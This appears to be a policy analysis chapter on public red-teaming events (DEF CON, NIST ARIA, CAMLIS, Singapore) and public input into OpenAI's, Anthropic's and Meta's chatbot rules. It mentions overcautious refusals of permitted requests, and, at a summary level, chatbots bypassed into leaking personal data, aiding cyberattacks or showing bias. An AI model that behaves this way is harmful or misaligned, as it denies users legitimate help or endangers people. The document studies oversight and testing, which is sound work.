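The organisers' press release, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* (Business Wire), reports 2,244 participants. They tested models from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI on a platform built by Scale AI. Mislove (2023) called the event the first public one of its kind in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, written for the White House.

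News reports drew different lessons from the event. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* reported that the organisers found chatbots rather hard to trick into breaking their rules, while the news site CyberScoop wrote that the event had exposed wide gaps in the models' safety systems. Both can be right, because even if only one message in a hundred had produced a failure, 165,000 messages would have produced 1,650 failures.

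The full findings appeared the following year, written by staff from Humane Intelligence and two of the developers, Cohere and Google. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* quotes their assurance that they did the analysis independently, although they let all their partners in government, civil society and industry review the report in advance. This arrangement made the findings more likely to influence developers, because employees of at least two of them worked on the results. It also gave companies an early look at a report about their own products.

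There appears to be no public record of a developer changing a model, a release date or a policy because of the event. Changes may still have happened, since developers update their chatbots often and rarely explain each fix, and a company might prefer not to connect an improvement with an embarrassing failure at a hacker convention. Later official support for red teaming is poor evidence of the event's influence, because the White House had backed the event three months before anyone found anything.

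DEF CON's 2024 event was better designed to produce a change. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) calls it "less flashy and more procedural". It concentrated on how to report flaws in a single model, OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI. According to *To Err is AI* (2024), 495 hackers submitted evaluations to a panel that included representatives of OLMo's safety programme. The panel ruled on changes to OLMo's documentation and paid participants who showed that the public needed to know more about the model's purpose, abilities or hazards.

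A change to documentation alters only the wording and could leave the model as it was. Still, the participants knew who would rule on their reports and what that panel could change. The much larger 2023 event seems to have offered its participants nothing comparable.

### NIST's national pilot

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods for American industry and government, ran a pilot in September and October 2024 as part of its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that 457 people enrolled to attack three language models online. NIST's own count, in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025), is seven applications submitted by five organisations. The figures may differ because several applications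 can run on the same model.

The three scenarios were deliberately harmless stand-ins for serious risks:

- A television guide had to avoid giving away plots. Spoilers stood in for private, proprietary or dangerous information.
- A meal planner had to respect people's diets and preferences. Its mistakes stood in for the risks of personalised AI, such as harmful bias.
- A travel planner had to stick to real places and routes. Its errors stood in for false information that a model states with confidence.

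An application also failed if it was too cautious and withheld information the user was entitled to. This rule is sensible because a chatbot that refused every request would otherwise get a perfect score.

Harmless stand-ins let hundreds of strangers attack a system without producing dangerous material, but they also make the results easier for a developer to disregard. A company that learns its chatbot revealed the end of a television series won't withdraw the product unless it believes the chatbot would reveal a customer's medical history in the same way.

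NIST combined the red teamers' results with those of two other tests, one with scripted questions and one in which people used the applications normally. It published example scores for three applications, on a scale where 10 is the highest risk:

| Application | Scripted questions | Red teaming | Normal use | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| B, television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
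| C, meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications because each did a different task. But in all three examples, the overall score equals the worst of the three test results. Red teaming produced the worst result, and so determined the overall score, only for the travel planner. The television guide did worst in ordinary use, and the meal planner did worst on a short list of prepared questions. Three examples are too few to show that public red teaming generally adds little, but they are a reason to ask what it adds to cheaper tests.

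The pilot had no rule linking a bad score to a decision. *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, 2024) explains that NIST's evaluations can inform an organisation's decisions, but NIST doesn't set thresholds or recommend one technique over another. Developers would learn how their applications had performed and could then decide whether to act on the results. Since the example scores identify the applications only by letter, readers can't match a score to a product and check whether its maker fixed anything.

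Kennedy and colleagues, several of whom worked on these events, don't record a change to any tested model, release date or company policy. Their paper is short, but they had good reason to mention one. The ARIA programme's visible output is guidance on testing. It published the pilot report in November 2025, and NIST followed it in September 2026 with a manual for planning similar evaluations. Any influence the 457 participants had was probably on how NIST thinks AI should be tested.

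### The unpublished CAMLIS report

The pilot also served as a qualifying round for an in-person exercise at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning in information security, held in Arlington, Virginia, in late October 2024. Organisers invited the 30 highest scorers. One of them, who has a doctorate in the humanities, wrote in *Red Teaming 2* that it was striking that developers now have to worry about someone with that background breaking their models. That supports the organisers' belief that people outside computer science can be useful testers.

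Four developers had applied to have their systems tested. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, the systems were Meta's language model Llama, the AI modelling platform Anote, an avatar generator from Synthesia and a security product from Robust Intelligence. In two days the teams found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. Some systems could be led to disclose personal data or help with cyberattacks, and one model's safeguards failed in several languages other than English.

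The participants also had to assess a NIST framework that lists the risks of generative AI. They reportedly found some of its categories too vague to use. This feedback was perhaps the exercise's best chance of changing a policy, because NIST wrote the framework and could have revised it.

NIST did not publish the report. According to The Decoder's summary of an August 2025 WIRED investigation, several people familiar with the matter said officials had withheld the findings to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said it had been "very difficult" to publish such work even under President Biden. One anonymous participant suspected hostility to anything connected with diversity, and another theory was that the government's priorities had moved to weapons of mass destruction. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

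The participant with the humanities doctorate gives a similar account in *unofficial publication*, noting that it was January 2025 and inviting readers to draw their own conclusions. The account confirms that a report existed and is consistent with the timing WIRED reported, but the participant doesn't claim to have been told why the report wasn't published.

Political caution seems the most likely explanation, though the evidence for it comes mostly from anonymous sources. General hostility to red teaming is less likely, because the Trump administration called for this kind of testing in its July 2025 AI plan. NIST published the ARIA pilot report that November, and CAISI, a NIST centre, worked with the company Gray Swan on a later contest, described in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. The pilot report, however, was about recipes and television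 plots, and its example scores named no products. The CAMLIS report was about the products of four known companies and used a framework that covered misinformation, a term NIST was to remove under the July plan.

Company representatives attended the exercise, so the four developers could have learned about the failures and repaired them. There appears to be no public record that any of them did. Withholding the report probably did more harm to people who did not attend, such as other developers with similar weaknesses and customers choosing between products. It also left outsiders without a way to check what the four companies did next, which is one reason to ask, before an event begins, who controls publication.

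Even a revised framework would now be poor evidence that the participants had influence. They wanted clearer categories, whereas the administration wanted certain subjects removed, and those subjects could be removed without anyone having read the report.

### Singapore's challenge in nine countries

Singapore's exercise in November and December 2024 tested AI models for stereotypes in English and eight regional languages. IMDA brought together 54 experts from nine countries for a half-day session, and more than 300 people from seven of those countries took part online afterwards. The models were Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1, Cohere's Aya and SEA-LION, which AI Singapore, a national programme, developed for Southeast Asian languages.

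Before the session, the experts in each national group discussed which prejudices mattered most in their country and chose the top three. India's group added caste to the list and South Korea's added physical appearance, neither of which had its own category in the scheme IMDA used for all nine countries. The participants therefore changed which prejudices the test covered. Few of the other events gave outsiders that much say over the questions.

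The experts, acting as ordinary, well-meaning users, recorded 1,335 successful attempts to elicit bias. Gender bias made up 26% of them. Regional languages accounted for 69% and English for 31%, which IMDA takes as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English. That is plausible, but the figures don't show how often attempts in each language succeeded. If participants had also written 69% of their messages in regional languages, the models could have been equally biased in English and regional languages. IMDA acknowledges that participants' language skills affected the result and treats its findings as indicative.

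Singapore did more with its data than the American organisers appear to have done with theirs. It published a full evaluation report in 2025. GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives* reports that the minister Josephine Teo presented it as a way to test across cultures that no one country could cover alone. Singapore also produced a testing method that other countries could reuse, and India's national AI programme was considering a similar exercise. IMDA planned to turn the data into benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that a developer can run on each new model. A finished benchmark would let developers keep using the participants' work long after the event, but IMDA had only announced the plan, and its account of the next challenge doesn't mention a benchmark.

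The next challenge tested data protection instead of stereotypes. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes how more than 80 people from 14 countries tried to extract protected data from simulated applications. The applications again did worse in some languages than in English. In GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*, an IMDA official warned that safeguards can look robust in English and "quietly fail" in other languages. But the challenge did not test any commercial products, and nobody repeated the stereotype tests on newer versions of the original four models, so these exercises cannot show whether the models improved.

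The 2024 challenge also does not seem to have led to any documented change to a model, release date or company policy. Such a change would be most likely in SEA-LION, because its developer, AI Singapore, was a partner in the exercise and so had both the findings and the power to act on them.

### Improving a system and informing the public

It may be unfair to judge these events only by what developers changed. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) draws on observation of DEF CON in 2023 and interviews with 28 people who do red teaming professionally, as amateurs or in education. It distinguishes instrumental public feedback, which improves a system, from deliberative feedback, which builds public judgment. A tester's bad conversation with a system can become a dataset entry or a rule for engineers to apply. It can also start a discussion about whether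 people want such a system in their schools and who should answer for its mistakes.

Adversarial Nibbler, a contest that collected failures of image generators, was mainly instrumental. A community event in the Greenwood district of Tulsa, Oklahoma, was mainly deliberative, because participants explored what AI might mean for Black life as well as testing its faults. DEF CON combined the two. Company surveys on how chatbots should behave are mostly instrumental, since staff turn the answers into rules.

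This distinction is useful because a student might leave DEF CON better able to question her school's next software purchase, even if no developer read her results. But it can also make failure hard to detect, since organisers can always call an event educational if nothing came of its findings. Interviews are good evidence that people value what they learn, but they don't show that participants later acted differently, and the interviewees were already involved in red teaming. One person at the Tulsa event thought it was far too advanced for the beginners there, which suggests that even the educational benefit depends on preparation.

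Some participants also worried about who benefits. A community-college student told the researchers that she welcomed the chance to shift power and make AI development fairer. But she feared that participants were giving developers valuable data, perhaps without realizing it, while the companies got credit for listening. Her concern resembles what Sloane and colleagues call "participation as work", except that here volunteers may also believe they are exercising oversight.

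In defence of the events, the organisers, Kennedy and colleagues, argue that in-house testers tend to rely on the developer's own list of harms and are often too similar to each other, so they miss failures that a whole country's residents would find. Small companies often can't afford expert red teams. Kennedy and colleagues also think that when a public body runs the event, civil society keeps some power over which harms developers have to consider.

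Both sides have a point, and who gets the data makes a large difference. The student's description is fairly accurate if only the developers can use the data, but if everyone can, volunteers have contributed to something public, even though companies benefit too. NIST planned to release its anonymised conversations for public use. CAMLIS weakens the organisers' argument about public bodies, because having a government partner there did not ensure public access to the findings.

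### Testing for stereotypes about oneself

Participants in events that test for prejudice have to read insults as well as supply data. The people most likely to recognise a prejudice are those it targets, and they have to spend the session prompting an AI system to produce insults about them.

In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) measured how people are affected by testing chatbots for prejudice against their own group. They recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside the Seoul area, a group that many employers and prospective in-laws regard as inferior. Each participant spent 45 minutes trying to get a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini to express this prejudice, and completed psychological questionnaires before and after. The researchers screened out applicants who showed signs of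 trauma, monitored distress during the session and offered a guided meditation after it.

The participants made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful. They based many of their scenarios on their own lives. One had worked as a private tutor and knew that parents in some neighbourhoods would hire only graduates of prestigious universities. An outsider could easily miss this bias because it looks like a fair judgment of merit.

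But the study had no comparison group of outsiders, so it can't show how many of the 52 successes someone from a prestigious university would also have found. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work that offers better evidence on that point. In that work, members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversations as more harmful than other people did.

The harms are better documented. Distress and negative emotions rose sharply during the session. Participants became more conscious of stigma and thought less well of their group, although the latter change was barely statistically significant. Their individual self-esteem didn't measurably change. The researchers recommended follow-up support for five of the 20 participants, whose worrying reactions included a pounding heartbeat, shame and a feeling that their future might not go well.

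Yet 14 of the 20 said that 45 minutes was too short, and many felt empowered by protecting others from harm. Excluding stereotyped people from this work would be patronising. But the researchers chose people at lower risk and looked after them carefully, and a crowded contest with prizes for finding the most failures would probably do neither. They measured feelings straight after the task, so the results don't show how long the distress lasted. Tawana Petty's exhaustion in Detroit came from years of giving testimony that changed little. Red teamers may be similarly disappointed if they go through this distress and never hear whether anyone fixed the problem.

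### Why findings rarely reach a launch decision

CyberScoop noted that the models at DEF CON were already on the market, and Kennedy and colleagues describe the targets of the three 2024 exercises as production models. The developers had therefore already decided to launch. They could still repair, restrict or withdraw a model, but withdrawal would have cut off paying customers and the businesses that had built products on it. Repair is far less disruptive and is a reasonable response to most individual failures.

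A short event also tends to produce the wrong kind of evidence for stronger action, such as withdrawing a product. An executive at one of the CAMLIS companies who heard that the teams had found 139 ways around the safeguards would still need to know how many applied to her product, how many attempts they took, how much harm they could do and whether a competitor's product was any better. All language models fail sometimes, so a list of failures rarely gives a developer a reason to reverse a launch it has already approved.

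The results are also slow to appear. DEF CON's findings came out the year after the event, and NIST took about thirteen months to publish its pilot report. AI developers often release new models faster than that, so by the time outsiders can read about a failure, the company can truthfully say it has replaced the model.

None of the four events appears to have had a stopping condition, meaning a test result, fixed in advance, that would oblige the sponsor to halt or delay a system. Without one, managers weigh each finding alongside their release schedule and sales target. NIST's refusal to set thresholds is defensible, since a measurement institute can't know what level of risk is acceptable for every use, but nobody else set any either.

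Findings from a public event could still influence the next launch if the developer adds the failures to the tests that its next model must pass. Singapore's planned benchmarks would make this easier. This is the most realistic way for a public event to affect a launch decision, but it depends on developers choosing to run the tests and act on bad results.

Testing closer to launch is quite different from these public events. Between May and August 2025, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute helped OpenAI test and improve safeguards in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI gave them unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models without any guardrails, and internal policy documents. They had months rather than an afternoon, and they could find out why a safeguard failed. They were also government specialists working under confidentiality. Companies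 are unlikely, with good reason, to give a model without guardrails to 2,000 convention attendees.

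## Public input to chatbot rules at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta

Red teamers test whether a chatbot follows its rules, but some developers have also asked the public what the rules should be. Their answers could matter more than any single report of a failure, because a rule applies to every conversation it covers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have each consulted about a thousand people or more. So far, outsiders can trace only a few sentences of that input into the rules of a released product.

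### OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec is a public document that describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. The company first released it in May 2024 and trains its models to follow it. Some of its rules are about very serious matters, such as biological weapons, and others are about trivial ones, such as swearing. In the version of October 2025, OpenAI (2025) gives each rule one of five levels of authority, which determine who can set it aside:

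- Root: nobody can set the rule aside during a conversation. The ban on manipulating the political views of particular people is at this level.
- System: only OpenAI can, for instance to treat teenagers differently from adults. The rule against writing erotica is here.
- Developer: a business that builds its own product on the model can change the rule. One example is the rule against giving definitive medical or legal advice.
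- User: the person typing can change the rule with an explicit instruction, for instance by asking for a one-sided argument instead of a balanced one.
- Guideline: context is enough. Someone who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly allowed it to swear.

OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of 16 models from six companies, gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 an average adherence score of 79%, with lower scores on some important rules, including the one on political manipulation. If a member of the public gets a rule changed, OpenAI's goal for the chatbot therefore changes, but the chatbot's behavior may not.

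### The survey of August 2025

OpenAI had been preparing to consult the public on the Spec for some time. It funded the Democratic Inputs projects in 2023 and revised the Spec in February 2025, partly in response to outside feedback. The post announcing the revision, *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), also mentions pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed proposed rules and the model's behaviour.

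The main study came out on 27 August 2025 as OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025). It also had about 1,000 participants, who lived in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. They had to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. They did not read the Spec. The study worked like this:

1. Researchers chose prompts on which people could reasonably disagree about the best answer.
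2. They generated four answers to each prompt. Three represented different realistic opinions about how to respond, and the fourth came from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model.
3. Each participant ranked the answers to between 5 and 20 prompts and explained the ranking. Participants also scored criteria that the researchers had written and added their own.
4. A reasoning model, which OpenAI called the Model Spec Ranker, put the same answers in the order that the Spec seemed to require.
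5. The researchers compared the two rankings.

On average, participants agreed with the ranker about 80% of the time. OpenAI describes its data as pairwise preferences, so it seems to have compared answers two at a time. Each set of four answers contains six pairs, so a typical participant would have disagreed with the ranker on about one pair per set. The 80% figure is good but less impressive than it sounds, because two random rankings would agree on about half the pairs.

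Agreement was high on honesty, admitting uncertainty, fairness and objectivity. Most of the disagreement was about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI summarised the result by writing that people "largely agree with the Spec", but the participants had not read it. They were asked about answers instead of rules, which is reasonable because most people would struggle to predict what an abstract principle implies for a particular conversation. As a result, the 80% measures agreement with one model's interpretation of the Spec. OpenAI warns that the Spec leaves a lot open, and that a different model might have ranked the answers differently.

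OpenAI also warns that it had already trained the ranker on human preference data. The ranker might therefore rank the answers people like higher even where the Spec gives little guidance. Having the same model rank the answers without the Spec would be a simple way to check. If it still agreed with participants 75% of the time, the Spec would account for little of the 80% agreement. The study reports no such comparison.

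### Turning disagreement into proposals

Nobody asked the participants to draft rules, so OpenAI had to infer rules from their rankings and comments. It tried two methods.

In the automated method, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements and proposed changes to the Spec. The ranker then reranked the answers under the revised text, and OpenAI kept the proposals that brought the ranker's rankings closer to the participants'. The researchers gave the model either large batches of conversations or one conversation at a time, and the two sets of proposals overlapped a good deal.

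In the other method, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes. A reasoning model then judged whether participants' written explanations supported each proposal, contradicted it or were irrelevant to it. This took more work but caught things the automated method missed. For one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants wanted the chatbot to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent.

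Both methods involve a large step from particular cases to general rules. Suppose most participants prefer an answer that helps a user write a speech for a local candidate. They may think chatbots should help with all political speeches, or only that this speech was harmless, or they may just have found the other three answers badly written. OpenAI admits that the step is "not an exact science" and that it would need to go back and ask people about the proposed change. It did not do so, and the participants never approved the final proposals.

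### What OpenAI adopted, deferred and rejected

OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. Staff weighed public preferences against safety policy, product changes already under way and risks that the survey could not detect. They separated changes of principle from clarifications, where people wanted something the Spec's principles already supported. OpenAI acknowledged that it was less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in the order of authority.

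OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the study, and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) give matching accounts of three decisions:

| What participants favoured | OpenAI's decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience, whatever the politician, party or campaign | Adopted | A clarification of what the Spec already allowed |
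| More political content tailored to particular people or groups | Rejected | Risk of individual political targeting on a large scale |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | In line with OpenAI's earlier intentions, but it needed more research and product work |

The political clarification is fairly easy to trace in the Spec. According to OwnYourAI, the earlier text allowed "general persuasive political content" that did not exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group. The new text allowed content for "an unspecified or broad audience", regardless of topic. In its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI credits public input from the collective alignment process for several improvements in the update of 12 September 2025, sixteen days after the study came out. The new wording appears at root level in the October 2025 Spec, next to an example in which the model agrees to write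 a persuasive speech for a candidate.

This is a better record of how input affected a decision than any of the four red-teaming events seems to have left, and it is reasonable to conclude that the survey caused the change in wording. But the policy hardly changed, because the older text already allowed persuasive political writing. The new sentence mainly means that the model shouldn't refuse a request because it names a real politician. This could still spare many users a pointless refusal. *SpecEval* can't show whether it did, because GPT-4.1 came out before the change.

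The clarification also helps ordinary users more than political campaigns. Under its *Political campaigning restrictions*, OpenAI prohibits campaigns from using its products to create emails and text messages for distribution, and bans segmented messages even if a person checks them first. The survey was about the Spec, so OpenAI would have had to change a different document to satisfy a participant who wanted looser rules for campaigns.

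At least two other passages may have come from the survey. The October 2025 Spec tells the model to treat indirect expressions of suicidal intent as seriously as explicit ones, the preference the researcher had inferred. It also allows the model to explain that a theory or practice has no supporting evidence, and includes an example in which the model criticises "conversion therapy" for gay and trans people. Both passages fit subjects the study discussed and are in chapters that OpenAI revised with public input, according to the September release note.

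However, the suicide passage has other plausible causes. The day before the study came out, the parents of a sixteen-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. By early October the company was updating its default model with advice from mental-health experts. OpenAI would very likely have strengthened this part of the Spec in 2025 without the survey, though the survey may have influenced the wording.

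### Where OpenAI overruled the participants

OpenAI's statement that it had "adopted changes from the disagreements" is accurate, but the company kept its own policy, at least for the time being, in both cases where participants are known to have wanted a different one. Similarly, in Font and colleagues' study of Spanish local authorities, proposals that challenged existing policy were less likely to succeed.

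OpenAI's argument for refusing tailored political content is good. The danger is that somebody will make the same request a million times with different names, but a participant who ranks answers to a single request sees only one user who wants a letter to one neighbour. OpenAI notes that it designed the study to reveal individual preferences, without necessarily considering such wider effects.

The weakness in this argument is that OpenAI could have asked again. It could have explained mass targeting to a few hundred participants, let them discuss it and recorded whether they changed their minds. Citizens' assemblies work roughly this way. If the participants had still favoured tailored content, OpenAI could have refused, openly overruling an informed opinion. Instead, the company decided for itself how much weight their view would have deserved if they had known more.

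OpenAI was already considering allowing erotica when the public asked for it. Its May 2024 Spec had raised the idea, and users then wrote in to support a "grown-up mode". About seven weeks after the survey came out, OpenAI said that it would allow erotica for adults. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the plan by saying that the company was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). The Spec published later that month still barred erotica in most contexts. The survey could have been only one influence among several on what the company did afterwards, and probably a minor one next to demand from paying users.

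### The Spec after the survey

OpenAI rewrote much of the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. The new version, presented in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, groups the rules under five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. The release note, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, adds that OpenAI adjusted some default behaviours and dropped most of its detailed style guidance. The note does not mention political content or the survey.

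The public's clarification about broad audiences has probably survived in substance, though perhaps not word for word. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the old and new versions similar in philosophy and in practice, despite many line edits and relocated passages. But he was judging the whole document, and no one may have remarked on a change to that one sentence.

The public's contribution would be easier to protect if the Spec identified it. The October 2025 version has explanatory notes beside many rules, and in one of them OpenAI credits users and developers with supporting a grown-up mode. In the note beside the political rule, OpenAI explains its caution about persuasion but doesn't mention the survey. A future editor who shortens that rule might not know that a thousand people contributed to it.

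The release notes for the Spec's updates in October and December 2025 and in August and October 2026 do not credit any new public survey either. In *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI wrote that it was investing in methods like collective alignment "to help keep humanity in control" of how people use AI and how developers shape it. That purpose is much larger than the survey's best-documented result, which is a clarified sentence.

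### The limits OpenAI states

OpenAI is unusually frank about the study's weaknesses. The sample was small, and the English requirement excluded most of the world's population. The example answers dated from before OpenAI changed how its models handle risky requests. Participants also judged each subject separately, so someone could support erotica without having to consider children's safety or users who become emotionally dependent on a chatbot.

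The choice of prompts is probably the most important limit. Participants could choose among four answers to a question OpenAI had picked, but they had no obvious way to raise a subject the company had left out. Someone who thought ChatGPT should not act as a companion to lonely people at all could complain about particular answers, and a researcher might or might not have turned the complaint into a proposal. Even the mothers in Arnstein's playground example could name what they wanted.

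The study also focused on preferences that participants shared. This is sensible for a document that sets one default for everyone, but it left OpenAI's staff to settle the most divisive questions with little help from the public. OpenAI suggests that it might one day offer several sets of defaults that reflect different values. Until then, an average can hide a sharp split. If 60% of participants want a chatbot to joke about religion and 40% find it offensive, the jokes count as the public's preference, though many Christians or Muslims might have voted against them.

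OpenAI writes that "increasing legitimacy" was a key goal of the exercise, and lists as a limitation that a process with so many automated parts may not provide enough of it. OpenAI also published its dataset of rankings and comments, which a company interested only in appearances would have had little reason to do. Outsiders can use the data to look for preferences that OpenAI overlooked.

### Anthropic's public constitution

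Anthropic had gone further in 2023 by training a model on principles that members of the public wrote. It worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that develops ways to involve the public in decisions about technology. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) describe the experiment in *Collective Constitutional AI*.

Anthropic uses a written "constitution" to train its Claude models. At the time, a model criticised and rewrote its own answers according to principles from the constitution. It then compared pairs of answers and chose the one that followed a given principle better, and Anthropic used those choices to train the model further. A different list of principles would therefore produce a somewhat different model.

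About 1,000 American adults took part, roughly matching the population by age, gender, income and region. They used Polis, a website where people vote on each other's short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Unlike OpenAI's participants, they could raise their own subjects, although the organisers supplied some initial statements and removed others that were irrelevant or hateful.

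The researchers kept statements that had broad support across the opinion groups, merged those that overlapped and rewrote them to fit the training method. One became an instruction to choose the response most "understanding of, adaptable, accessible, and flexible" to people with disabilities. The researchers dropped statements that divided the groups, such as those on whether an AI should put the common good before individual rights.

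About half of the ideas and values in the public's constitution were also in Anthropic's. The public put more weight on objectivity and accessibility, and its principles more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid.

Huang and colleagues then trained one model on each constitution:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Language and mathematics | About equal |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness, as people rated them | About equal |
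| Social bias, in nine categories such as age and disability | The public's model was less biased in all nine |
| Political opinions | Similar |

The experiment showed that a company could train a model on the public's principles without making it less capable, which was not obvious beforehand. It is weaker evidence that the public wrote better principles, because the researchers compared only one model of each kind and the staff who translated the statements into principles also influenced the result.

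Anthropic did not release the public's model, but in March 2024 it stated in its documentation for Claude 3, a widely used product, that it had added a principle from this research to encourage respect for disability rights. Anthropic's own list had no such principle, so the company very likely would not have added one without the public vote.

The public did influence one principle, however. Anthropic doesn't appear to have explained why it adopted that one and left out the public's other principles that its own constitution lacked. One reason may be that disability was among the categories where the public's model did noticeably better on the bias test. The principle was also easy to accept, since it is hard to imagine anyone inside the company objecting to it. Anthropic reported that Claude 3 was less biased than its predecessors on the same kind of test, but it had changed a great deal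 else about the model, so nobody can tell how much the principle affected Claude 3's behaviour.

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a long essay on the character and values it wants Claude to have. The disability principle, the public's most visible contribution, is not a separate rule in the essay, so it lasted less than two years in its original form. Some of its substance may remain, because the essay lists fairness and the safety of vulnerable groups as things for Claude to consider. Anthropic sought comments from outside experts and earlier Claude models while writing the essay, but it does not appear to have repeated the public vote.

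### Meta's community forums

Meta has consulted more people than either OpenAI or Anthropic. It runs "community forums" with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, using a method called deliberative polling. Participants answer a questionnaire, read balanced briefing material, discuss it in small online groups, put questions to experts, and then answer the questionnaire again. A control group answers the questionnaire without the discussions, so the researchers can estimate how much deliberation changed people's opinions.

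This deals with one of the main weaknesses of OpenAI's survey, which is that people gave their first reactions. In the first large forum, in December 2022, more than 6,000 people from 32 countries discussed bullying and harassment in virtual reality. A forum on generative AI followed in October 2023, with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. A later forum included people from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey.

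Majorities in the 2023 forum thought chatbots should be able to use past conversations to improve their answers, and that they could behave like humans, as long as users knew about it in both cases. Both results suited Meta. It had launched chatbot characters with celebrities' faces in September 2023, a few weeks before the forum met, so participants approved of human-like chatbots after Meta had already decided to offer them. Its assistant began remembering personal details in early 2025. The forum could have encouraged that, but OpenAI had added memory to ChatGPT a year earlier, and Meta would probably have wanted to match it anyway.

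Meta does not appear to have publicly attributed any specific product decision to a forum. Stanford published the forum results, but outsiders also need to see Meta's detailed chatbot rules to tell whether participants' opinions influenced them, and Meta kept those rules private for years.

Some of Meta's chatbot rules became public in August 2025, when Reuters obtained an internal document that permitted the company's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. Few of the forum participants who accepted human-like chatbots can have meant to accept such conversations. The forum's questions were too general to reveal such a rule, and the Reuters enquiry had more effect on Meta's rules than the forums are known to have had.

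### Why participation stayed piecemeal

Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023), in *Going public*, looked at the companies from the inside. They interviewed 12 people, a mix of industry practitioners and experts on the subject, about how commercial AI labs involve the public. The interviewees generally believed that participation could make AI better for society. But they described a piecemeal approach that gave participants no power over decisions and had little lasting effect on the labs. Five obstacles kept coming up:

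- Participation costs a lot of money and staff time.
- It is "atomised", meaning that individual teams do it separately and their work does not add up.
- Staff worry about exploiting the people who take part.
- Companies have no incentive to be open about what they do.
- A general-purpose model has no clear context of use, so it is hard to decide who should take part.

The last obstacle, which is specific to AI developers, is that they can't easily single out an affected group to consult. This helps explain why they prefer large surveys. Amsterdam could identify the people whom Smart Check would score and invite their representatives. OpenAI's models serve hundreds of millions of people, who use them for homework, legal letters and companionship, so almost everybody has some claim to be affected. A company that can't say whom to invite will tend to invite a cross-section of the public, which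 has no organisation that can complain if the company ignores it.

Twelve interviews are too few to show how common each obstacle was across the industry, and people who agree to discuss participation probably care about it more than their colleagues do. Their pessimism is therefore more convincing, since they had reasons to describe their field favourably.

Some of this has changed since 2023. Public input can now go into a published document, the Model Spec, and OpenAI's survey team worked with the people who decide what it contains. The study's acknowledgements thank Altman, a small sign that it wasn't the project of one isolated team. OpenAI was also more open than the interviews would suggest, since it published its data and described proposals it had rejected. Its use of specific conversations supplied some of the missing context, and automation reduced the work of reading thousands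 of comments.

Automation may have worsened participants' lack of power, though. A company that uses a model to read comments, propose rules and predict whether people would approve can consult a million people without answering any of them. The obstacle that mattered most to Groves and colleagues' conclusion also remains. None of the three companies gave participants a vote on the final rules, a right to a reply or any means of delaying a release.

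### The companies' case

The companies can reasonably defend treating public input as advisory. A thousand people, about a third of them American and all able to read English, have no mandate to set rules for hundreds of millions of others. If OpenAI had followed the survey, it would have allowed political messages tailored to a voter's fears because a small sample had liked some examples. Citizens' assemblies are usually advisory for similar reasons, though their sponsors, unlike the companies, answer to voters.

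The companies can also point out that most people never change a chatbot's settings, so even a small improvement in a default rule may reach more people than any decision that Melbourne's panel or Oakland's commission influenced. On this view, an early experiment should not be judged by how many sentences it changed. OpenAI described its study as a first test of the whole process, from collecting preferences to revising the Spec, and Anthropic could not have known how the public's principles would affect a model until it trained one.

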